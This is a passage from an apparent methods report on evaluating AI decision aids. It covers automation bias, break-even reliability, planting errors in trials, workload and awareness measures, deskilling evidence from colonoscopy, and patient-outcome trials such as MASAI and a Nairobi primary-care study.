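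The doctors with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% and those with flawed ones 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors affected half the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

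*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

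Some of the harm from wrong advice may have little to do with whether it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. This suggests that replacing the software with a human adviser who made the same mistakes wouldn't solve the problem.

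### How reliable an aid has to be

Suppose people score 95% when the aid is right, 40% when it is wrong, and 80% alone. If r is the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which its advice is correct, their average score with the aid is

r × 95 + (1 − r) × 40

This equals 80 when r is 40/55, or about 73%. When r is lower, people do better without the aid, even though the aid is right far more often than wrong.

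The same calculation works for any aid:

break-even reliability = loss when wrong ÷ (gain when right + loss when wrong)

In the example, the gain is 15 points and the loss is 40. Two of the experiments supply real figures:

| | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Break-even reliability | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 15 | 40 | 73% | |
| Pilots in icing (stalls) | 12 | 59 | 83% | 70% |
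| Dermatologists | 16 | 18 | 53% | 87.5% |

The dermatologists lost much less from wrong advice than the pilots did, partly because they were less accurate on those cases even without advice. Alone, they were right on only 52% of the questions that the model got wrong, compared with 73% of the others. Studies should therefore measure the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice against unaided people's accuracy on the same problems, not against one overall average.

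A rule of thumb from Wickens and Dixon, cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, puts the threshold at 70% to 75%, close to the example, but it varies by task. To find it for a particular task, an evaluator can test the aid at several levels of reliability, as Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman (2002) did with aids that were right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, a study of vehicle recognition, used the same three levels and found a threshold of about 55%. The aid in that study made people faster but not more accurate overall.

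In the Air Force's second sprint, 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and the earlier calculation for three linked tools gave 73%. Both figures are close to the break-even point in the example. Whether such tools help a crew depends on how well the crew handles the 27% to 30% of recommendations that are invalid, and the Air Force has published nothing about that.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful and assumes that people check equally carefully no matter how reliable the aid is. If crews check less carefully as the aid improves, so that their score when it is wrong falls from 40% to 15%, the break-even point rises from 73% to 81%.

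### How to plant errors

Unless a test includes wrong advice, an evaluator can't measure the loss from it and so can't calculate the break-even point. A good aid takes a long time to make mistakes on its own, so evaluators usually plant some.

#### How many

In the small trial outlined earlier, eight crews each solve 20 problems with the aid. Planting wrong advice on three of each crew's 20 problems gives 24 decisions made with wrong advice. The crews swap problem sets, so other crews solve the same problems without the aid, for comparison. The share of mistakes caught has a margin of error of at least 20 points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish crews that catch most mistakes from crews that catch hardly any.

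Planting more mistakes would reduce the margin of error but could change how people behave. Half the recommendations in the flawed set given to the Pakistani doctors were wrong, and people would soon stop using a tool that unreliable. A crew that finds several mistakes in an hour will start checking everything, so it will look more careful in the test than it would be on the job.

The planted errors also distort the average score, so the evaluator has to correct for them. Suppose the aid is normally wrong 5% of the time, but the test makes it wrong 15% of the time. If crews score 95 with correct advice and 40 with wrong advice, their raw average is 86.8. Weighting the two scores by the normal error rate gives 92.3, which is the figure to compare with the score of unaided crews.

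#### How plausible

The best errors to plant are ones the aid has already made. Developers see plenty of these while building a tool. One of the Air Force's tools, for example, chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Invented errors can be too easy to spot, and an absurd one early on could lower a crew's trust for the rest of the session. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated a system's performance at 95 when it made no mistakes, 66 when it missed someone in a plausible way and 54 when the miss was implausible.

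An error planted in the aid's advice must also be detectable from the information participants have. Otherwise, the test measures only the software. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the Lahore University of Management Sciences registry entry for a trial of Pakistani doctors, specifies errors that are subtle but clinically significant and that trained doctors should be able to identify. An evaluator can check that an error is detectable by telling a few experts that the recommendation contains one and asking them to find it.

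Some planted errors should fall on hard problems, because real errors often do. Planting them only on easy problems, where unaided people rarely go wrong, would exaggerate the harm. Some should also be omitted warnings, such as a missing alert about a closed airfield. Otherwise the test will detect only commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice.

#### When

A planted error is a poor test until people have had time to form an opinion of the aid, which is why Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. It also shouldn't come right after an obvious failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised a coding agent that sometimes left defects without any visible sign. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a failure they could see, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that vigilance fades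 within minutes, so an error planted right after a visible failure would make people look far more alert than usual.

Within these limits, the positions of the errors should be random and differ between crews, so that one crew can't tell the next which problems to watch for. If the trial has two deadlines, the problems under each should include a share of the errors.

Planting errors is a better test of whether people catch wrong advice than asking how sure they feel. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often reported high confidence after missing a defect, and learning the outcome of the previous round didn't correct their overconfidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people also missed defects in a coding agent's work while feeling confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

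#### What to tell participants

Planting errors involves some deception, and participants should know in advance that the aid can be wrong. They don't need to know that someone made it wrong on purpose, or how often. *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025) disclosed in a public registry that some recommendations would contain deliberate flaws, but put the number in a field marked as hidden. The trial's other registry entry gives the number openly, so evaluators should check every public description of their trial for details they meant to hide.

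Before revealing the errors, the evaluator should ask participants which recommendations they doubted and why. This separates people who missed an error from people who noticed it and followed the advice anyway. The evaluator should then tell everyone which advice was wrong and what the right answer was, so that no doctor goes back to work with a false belief about a drug. This explanation should wait until the last crew has finished, or participants will tell others about the errors. Individual results should stay with the researchers, since a pilot who expects their employer to see the score will check the advice much more carefully than usual.

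After debriefing, a crew knows that the aid can fail. Manzey and colleagues found that learning this makes people check more. That is good training, but the crew can't serve as an unsuspecting one in the next trial. Where experienced crews are scarce, this is a reason not to plant errors in the first rough test of every prototype.

### Aids that rarely err

Developers of newer aids may reply that how people handle wrong advice matters less and less. The doctors in these trials used GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, which are far behind today's models, and an aid that is right in 99 of 100 cases is well above every break-even point in the table.

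An aid can improve people's average score even if they handle its wrong advice badly. Suppose the aid is right 99% of the time, and people using it score 95% when it is right and 10% when it is wrong. They make mistakes in about 5.9% of cases, compared with 20% when they work alone. Wrong advice causes only 0.9 of those 5.9 percentage points, so each mistake it causes would have to do about 17 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake to cancel the benefit. Most mistakes in a clinic or an office don't do that much extra harm, though a military strike on the wrong building might.

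Each mistake becomes more dangerous as an aid becomes more accurate, because people are worse at catching rare errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although even then they did worse than people working by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. If an aid is wrong 5% of the time and people catch four out of five mistakes, 1% of cases end badly, the same as with an aid that is wrong 1% of the time and that nobody checks.

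As an aid becomes more reliable, people depend on it more, but by less than the improvement justifies, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*. A crew can therefore reject a lot of sound advice and still miss the rare mistake, so a test of a very reliable aid needs to look for both errors.

Tests need to be much larger when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. Pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total, while 477 wrong diagnoses became right.

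The 0.2% is low mainly because the pathologists had so few chances to be misled. In 81 of the 120 readings, the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI, so at most 39 started with a correct diagnosis that the AI could spoil. The pathologists lost 12 of these, a rate of at least 31%. That is close to the 35% of right answers that the dermatologists gave up, although the dermatologists' model was wrong five times as often. The pathologists were much safer because their AI was more accurate, and there is no sign that they were better at resisting its mistakes than the dermatologists.

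Those 39 chances came from more than 5,000 readings. At the same error rate, the 160 aided decisions in the small trial would include about four pieces of wrong advice. Even if the aid made no mistakes in 160 decisions, its true error rate could still be almost 2%.

Planting errors therefore becomes more useful as aids improve, but each crew can face fewer of them. The most realistic test of a highly reliable aid gives each crew one planted error, late in a long run of good advice. Each crew then either catches the error or misses it, so measuring the share of mistakes caught to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 crews. A single experiment is unlikely to have that many, but a service that already trains its crews in simulators could plant one error in each crew's annual session and collect the results over several years.

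## Measuring workload, awareness and unaided skill

Planted errors show which mistakes a crew missed, but not why. One crew may have been too busy to check the advice, while another had time but had stopped paying attention. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to measure each crew's workload and attention as well as its decisions.

In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, a National Academies committee judged measures of workload and of situation awareness (how well people know what is going on) to be well validated. It was less confident about measures of trust in AI, because researchers had produced many competing versions without establishing which were reliable. Measures of how well a team copes with unexpected conditions were still at an early stage.

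### Workload

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), from 1988. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst. In the full version, they also choose which item in each of the 15 possible pairs added more to their workload, and these choices determine each item's weight. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings.

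The average of the six workload ratings can hide a change in the kind of workload. If an aid cuts mental demand from 80 to 40 but raises frustration from 40 to 80, the average stays the same, so evaluators should publish all six ratings. People also use the scale differently, so comparing each person's ratings with and without the aid is better than comparing one person with another.

A secondary task measures an operator's spare capacity without relying on self-ratings. The operator puts the main job first but also does something simple, such as answering radio calls. Slower answers suggest the main job leaves less attention free. A task that is already part of the job works best, because an artificial one adds work the operator won't have in real use.

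Researchers can measure physiological signs throughout a task without interrupting it. When people concentrate harder, their pupils tend to widen and their heartbeat to become more regular. But pupils also react to light, and the heart reacts to movement and stress, so these signs are hard to interpret outside a controlled setting.

All three methods share a weakness, which these invented results illustrate:

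| | Either crew without the aid | Crew A with the aid | Crew B with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average NASA-TLX rating | 65 | 40 | 40 |
| Radio calls answered promptly | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 70% | 80% | 45% |

Crew A used its spare capacity to follow events more closely, while Crew B let the software do the work. The first two rows are identical because someone who has stopped thinking about the main job also finds it easy and has time for the radio. The Air Force's workload data from its sprints will therefore be hard to interpret without some measure of awareness.

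Even a real reduction in workload may do little to improve decisions. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people had lower workload and better awareness when the computer selected the option, but their performance improved only slightly.

### Situation awareness

The National Academies use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Endsley also developed the standard test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The evaluator stops a simulation at a moment the operators can't predict, blanks the screens and asks a few short questions. The simulation then continues, and the evaluator checks the answers against the simulation's records.

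For a control room where an aid recommends how to reroute electricity, the questions might be:

- Which lines are carrying more than 90% of their limit? (perceiving)
- Which of the current alarms is causing the others? (understanding)
- If nobody acts, which line will overload first? (projecting)

Operators who approve recommendations without following the reasoning may still answer the first question correctly, because they see the numbers all day, but they are more likely to fail the other two.

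Experts in the job should choose the questions and limit them to facts an operator would need to challenge the aid or take over from it. Otherwise the test penalizes an aid for sparing people details they don't need. Blanking the screens also makes SAGAT partly a memory test, and someone who knows where to look up a number may not remember it. Some researchers therefore leave the screens on and measure how long people take to answer. Crews that expect questions may start memorizing the display, so some runs should have no stops.

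Another test is to switch the aid off without warning and time how long the crew takes to make its next sound decision. In the same experiment by Endsley and Kaber, people performed best when the computer carried out the chosen action, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Testing only normal operation would therefore have favored the arrangement that left people least prepared for a failure.

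### Confidence, trust and satisfaction

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches their results, so that they are right in about 80% of the cases where they say they are 80% sure. To measure this, an evaluator asks after each decision how likely it is to be correct, and later compares the answers with the scores. These results are invented:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
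| Average stated confidence | 70% | 88% |
| Decisions that were correct | 68% | 75% |
| Overconfidence | 2 points | 13 points |

The aid made these people more accurate, but it raised their confidence by much more. They may now ask for a second opinion less often than they should.

Evaluators should compare average confidence with accuracy, and also compare confidence in right decisions with confidence in wrong ones. Someone who says "75%" every time and is right three times in four has an average confidence equal to their accuracy, but their confidence doesn't show which decisions to recheck. The second comparison matters most for planted errors, where a drop in confidence would be a useful warning sign.

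People should trust a poor aid less, so high trust isn't a benefit in itself. Instead of asking operators how much they trust an aid, an evaluator can ask them to predict what it will do in a particular situation, a method the National Academies describe. An operator who predicts that the aid will ignore cloud knows to check its choice of weapon when it's cloudy.

User satisfaction is weak evidence that an aid improved decisions. Users rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong, and they can't see what they would have decided without the aid. They may also like an aid because it lets them think less. Users' worries are weak evidence of harm for similar reasons. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI, but this doesn't show that they have lost any. Complaints can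 still be useful because they may explain why people ignore an aid.

### What people can do without the aid

All these measures describe people who have the aid. Testing whether it improves their own judgment requires measuring their performance without it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

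*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centers switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
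| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was marking growths.

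If the drop is real, it also affects how to read other trials, because unaided runs are a fair baseline only if using the aid hasn't changed how people work without it. Here, comparing days with and without AI after its introduction would show a gain of 2.9 points with the software. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' rate before the AI arrived, although chance could explain that difference.

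#### Objections to the Polish study

The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to AI at random, so anything else that changed could have caused the drop. The clinics became much busier in the second period, when examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, but hurried examinations would lower detection both with and without AI, and both rates were below the first period's 28.4%.

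The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which matters because doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. But the share of men rose, and men have more adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but such a coarse adjustment for age may have missed part of the difference. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that it is unclear whether all the patients examined without AI in the second period had been randomly assigned to that group.

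The drop was much larger among the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the fourteen men, whose rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Groups that start with an unusually high score often score lower later by chance, which may explain why some fell further than others, but not why the overall rate fell. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination didn't change. Budzyń and colleagues later described their work as "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

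#### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since tested the question with a better design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

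| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Most of their apparent gain afterwards disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which pushed up the group's average. Neither group had a statistically significant loss or gain in unaided skill.

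This is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also did no better with AI than without it, and may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Some found its alert sound disturbing. For the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases could have hidden a loss. A control group that never used AI would have revealed this.

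The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors still had AI on other days while the Norwegians had lost it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may disappear once the AI is gone. Doctors may get used to waiting for a marker to appear, which would be a habit rather than a lost skill. But even a temporary drop could harm patients examined on days when the system is down.

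The best evidence of lasting gains comes from a three-year, single-center study by Okumura and colleagues. According to *Endoscopy*'s editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors whose detection rate was already 25% or higher improved even in examinations without AI, while those with lower rates neither improved nor declined. Three years of ordinary practice could also explain the improvement, and some of the researchers had developed the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results for trainees who had learned with AI, but it included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain much of the difference.

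*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about Okumura's data, points out that doctors found large adenomas and cancers more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. It attributes this to AI drawing attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The explanation is uncertain because the patients weren't randomly assigned, but a test of unaided skill should still score serious misses separately from trivial ones.

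#### Learning a skill and keeping one

The Polish doctors were thought to be losing a skill they already had, but beginners risk never acquiring it. Lenharo describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

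Less effort may also be part of the explanation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with 585 people. Those who had practiced fraction problems with AI solved 71% of the test problems without it, compared with 77% for those who had practiced alone. The AI group also skipped more problems.

The way an AI aid helps people can affect how well they later perform without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a protocol for testing people after they have used AI, describes a trial in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI improved students' practice scores but lowered their later scores without it. A tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports another randomized experiment, in which people kept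 some of the gains from AI after losing access to it and showed no sign of harm.

Most of these experiments tested people shortly after a brief use of AI, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of use. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

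### A test of unaided skill

A simple protocol needs two groups and three tests:

1. Test every crew without the aid, on new problems and under a deadline.
2. Choose half the crews by lot to use the aid for several months. The others continue as before.
3. Test every crew again without the aid, on a second set of problems.
4. Take the aid away from the crews that had it, and test everyone a third time a month later.

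As in the earlier design, half the crews should start with each set of problems. The third test shows whether any loss came from a passing habit or has lasted.

Without a control group, practice could hide a loss here too. These scores are invented:

| | First test | Second test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews that used the aid | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| Crews that did not | 60 | 66 | +6 |

The crews that used the aid missed out on five points of improvement, but without the second row an evaluator would conclude that the aid did no harm. Practice effects can be large. In a logic puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who never asked for AI help improved substantially between the first and last unaided tests.

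That experiment also shows why researchers should assign the aid at random. In the last test, people who had asked for AI help gave 3.42 correct answers per minute, while the others gave 3.86. But people chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

The protocol needs many more crews than the small trial described earlier. If crews' improvement between tests has a standard deviation of 10 points, an evaluator needs about 17 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 64 for a 5-point difference. An organization that can't withhold the aid from half its crews can introduce it in stages and use the units that get it last as the control group.

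If the test finds a loss, the organization can add regular practice with the aid switched off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend this in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, and they also recommend recording performance with and without AI separately. They argue that losing some practice at a task the software does well is harmless if people keep the skills they need when it fails or misleads them.

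How much loss of unaided skill is acceptable depends on how often the aid will be unavailable. Suppose the aid raises crews' scores by 8 points while it works, but crews that rely on it score 6 points lower than before when it is down. Their average score still rises if the aid works more than 43% of the time. But a military network is most likely to fail during an attack, when mistakes do the most harm. If each point lost during an outage matters ten times as much, the aid has to work more than 88% of the time.

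## Following decisions through to outcomes

Better decisions should lead to better results, but they don't always. A doctor may prescribe the right drug to a patient who never takes it. Medicine has the best evidence on how often better decisions improve results, because researchers there have run controlled trials of decision support for decades and in some trials followed the patients afterwards.

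### Decades of reminders

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 controlled trials with 1.2 million patients. The software in these trials prompted clinicians to follow a recommendation, such as giving a vaccine, while they used the patient's electronic record. In a typical trial, 39.4% of patients in the control group received the recommended care. The software raised that share by 5.8 percentage points on average, so most patients still did not receive the recommended care.

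Only 30 trials reported yes-or-no results for patients, such as whether their blood pressure reached its target or whether they had a pulmonary embolism in hospital. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and in a quarter of these trials, patients did at least 0.7 percentage points worse with the software.

Even when the software works, simple arithmetic predicts a fall similar to the one from 5.8 points to 0.3. If a treatment prevents a heart attack in 5 of every 100 people who take it, software that gets the treatment to 5.8 more patients in every 100 prevents about 0.3 heart attacks per 100 patients. A trial would need about 1,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in treatment, but more than 150,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in heart attacks from 10% to 9.7%. This is the main reason trials of decision support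 usually measure only what clinicians do. A 2012 review led by Tiffani Bright found that 128 of 148 randomized trials had measured clinicians' actions and 29 had measured what happened to patients.

Earlier reviews counted successful trials instead of averaging effects. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management* (2011) found that the software improved care in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it (52%), and patients' results in 11 of 36 (31%). Most of those patient results were surrogates, such as blood tests. A companion review, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for acute care management*, found improved care in 22 of 35 studies (63%). Counting successes favors measures that can show an effect with few patients, so part of the gap between 52% and 31% may reflect trials too small to detect an effect on patients.

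The effects also varied far more than chance would explain. In a quarter of the trials, the software improved care by 10 to 62 points. It worked better in children's medicine and when clinicians had to give a reason for declining its advice, but Kwan and colleagues could not account for most of the variation. The average of 5.8 points is therefore a poor forecast for any one product. Low use may explain some of the weak results. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* that few researchers had systematically studied how often clinicians use the software. If clinicians use an aid for only a third of the patients it was meant for, its average effect across all those patients will be about a third of its effect when used.

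### When a surrogate can be trusted

Because outcome trials have to be so large, evaluators need to know when they can rely on a surrogate, an easier measure that stands in for the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice set out strict conditions in 1989. The treatment must change the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. People with the same surrogate value must also have the same chance of the outcome whether or not they were treated, which means that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome comes from changing the surrogate.

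Heart attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial assigned about 1,500 survivors, whose irregular beats had responded to the drugs, to take either the drugs or a placebo. Of those on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 on the placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate, irregular beats, but more than doubled the number of deaths, probably because they could also trigger fatal rhythms. Thomas Fleming and David DeMets warned in a 1996 article on misleading surrogates that a treatment can affect the outcome in ways the surrogate doesn't capture.

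Decision time can fail as a surrogate in the same way. Suppose crews without an aid succeed 80% of the time when they decide within five minutes and 50% of the time when they take longer. A new aid gets every crew to decide within five minutes. If the crews now succeed 80% of the time, decision time was a good surrogate. If they succeed only 55% of the time, the unaided crews probably decided quickly because their problems were easy, or the aid saved time by cutting out checks that mattered.

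Only a study that measures both a surrogate, such as time saved, and the outcome can show whether improving the surrogate improves the outcome, and a result for one aid may not hold for the next. Two stroke alerts might each save 11 minutes, one by getting the operating room ready sooner and the other by skipping a check for bleeding, but their patients would have different prospects.

### More cancers found, about as many missed

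The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomized about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancer.

The intermediate results were strong. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% with no significant rise in false alarms.

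Finding more cancers is still only a surrogate outcome, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

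MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, and its researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The result met that standard. It showed that AI doesn't make screening much worse at catching these cancers, but not that AI makes it better. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have a good chance of confirming a drop as small as the one observed.

For every 1,000 women, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers and was followed by about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If both figures are accurate, six of every seven extra cancers found were not matched by a reduction in interval cancers. Some of these would probably have been found at the next screening, so these women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm. Comparing the two groups at their next screening would help distinguish these cases, because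 the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the extra ones were found early.

The trial's sensitivity figures obscure this uncertainty. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. But the calculation counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including any that were harmless. If AI had found the same number of extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

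There are signs that the extra detections mattered. The position paper notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and its panel takes this as evidence of benefit. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89, though the trial was not designed to test that difference. It will take many years to learn whether fewer women die. Even if deaths don't fall, saving radiologists' time is still a benefit, provided that the results for patients are no worse.

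### Fewer strokes than the care score predicts

GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a trial in 77 Chinese hospitals, did find that stroke patients' outcomes improved with decision support software (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026, *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*). The software analyzed brain scans, classified the cause of each stroke and recommended treatment. The trial compared 38 hospitals that received it with 39 that continued as usual, and included 21,603 patients who reached hospital within a week of their first symptoms.

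| | Hospitals with the software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended care delivered | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| New vascular event within 3 months | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| New vascular event within 12 months | 4.0% | 5.5% |

After adjustment, the risk of a vascular event (another stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease) within three months was 26% lower with the software, and the plausible range was 7% to 42%. A drop of one event per 100 patients is a large benefit given how cheaply hospitals can copy the software.

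The small rise in recommended care can hardly explain the difference in vascular events. About 7.6 items of recommended care applied to the average patient, so a rise of 1.6 points means about 12 extra items per 100 patients. To account for the whole difference, one in every 12 of those items would have had to prevent an event within three months, which is implausible for ordinary treatments. The software may have improved things the score didn't cover, such as matching the drug to the cause of the stroke. If so, an evaluator who measured only the care score would have missed most of the benefit.

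The groups of hospitals may also have differed in other ways. The BMJ Group press release *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* mentions that differences in care patterns and in later outpatient care might have affected the findings. Randomizing 77 hospitals should balance such differences reasonably well, but less reliably than randomizing thousands of patients individually. Staff also knew whether they had the software.

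Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly. In results presented in 2024, disability was more common with the software (11.8% versus 9.6%), according to NeurologyLive. Chance could explain that gap, but patients probably care about disability as much as about another vascular event. One physician who reviewed the trial for a journal-rating service called the results slightly anomalous for this reason. Anyone who calls the software a success should therefore specify which outcome improved.

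### Better notes in Nairobi, no detectable change in patients

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult software sends what the clinician types to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell signals advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it before continuing.

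Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had given the software, AI Consult, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. Among clinicians without it, more than half of the treatment plans had an error the physicians considered meaningful, so there was plenty of room to improve.

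When Penda called patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff helped write it.

The physicians rated clinicians' notes, which are an imperfect record of what the clinicians did. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group were about 20% longer. A clinician who asks the right question but doesn't record the answer looks careless in the notes, and software that prompts for missing details will improve the notes even if the care stays the same. Two language models that also rated the records found larger reductions in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%, than the physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be partly because AI Consult had trained clinicians to write notes that meet a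 language model's criteria.

Asking patients also had problems. Of the patients whom the physicians judged to have received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. A clinic that judged its care by how few patients went elsewhere would therefore be rewarded for prescribing inappropriate medicines.

#### The randomized trial

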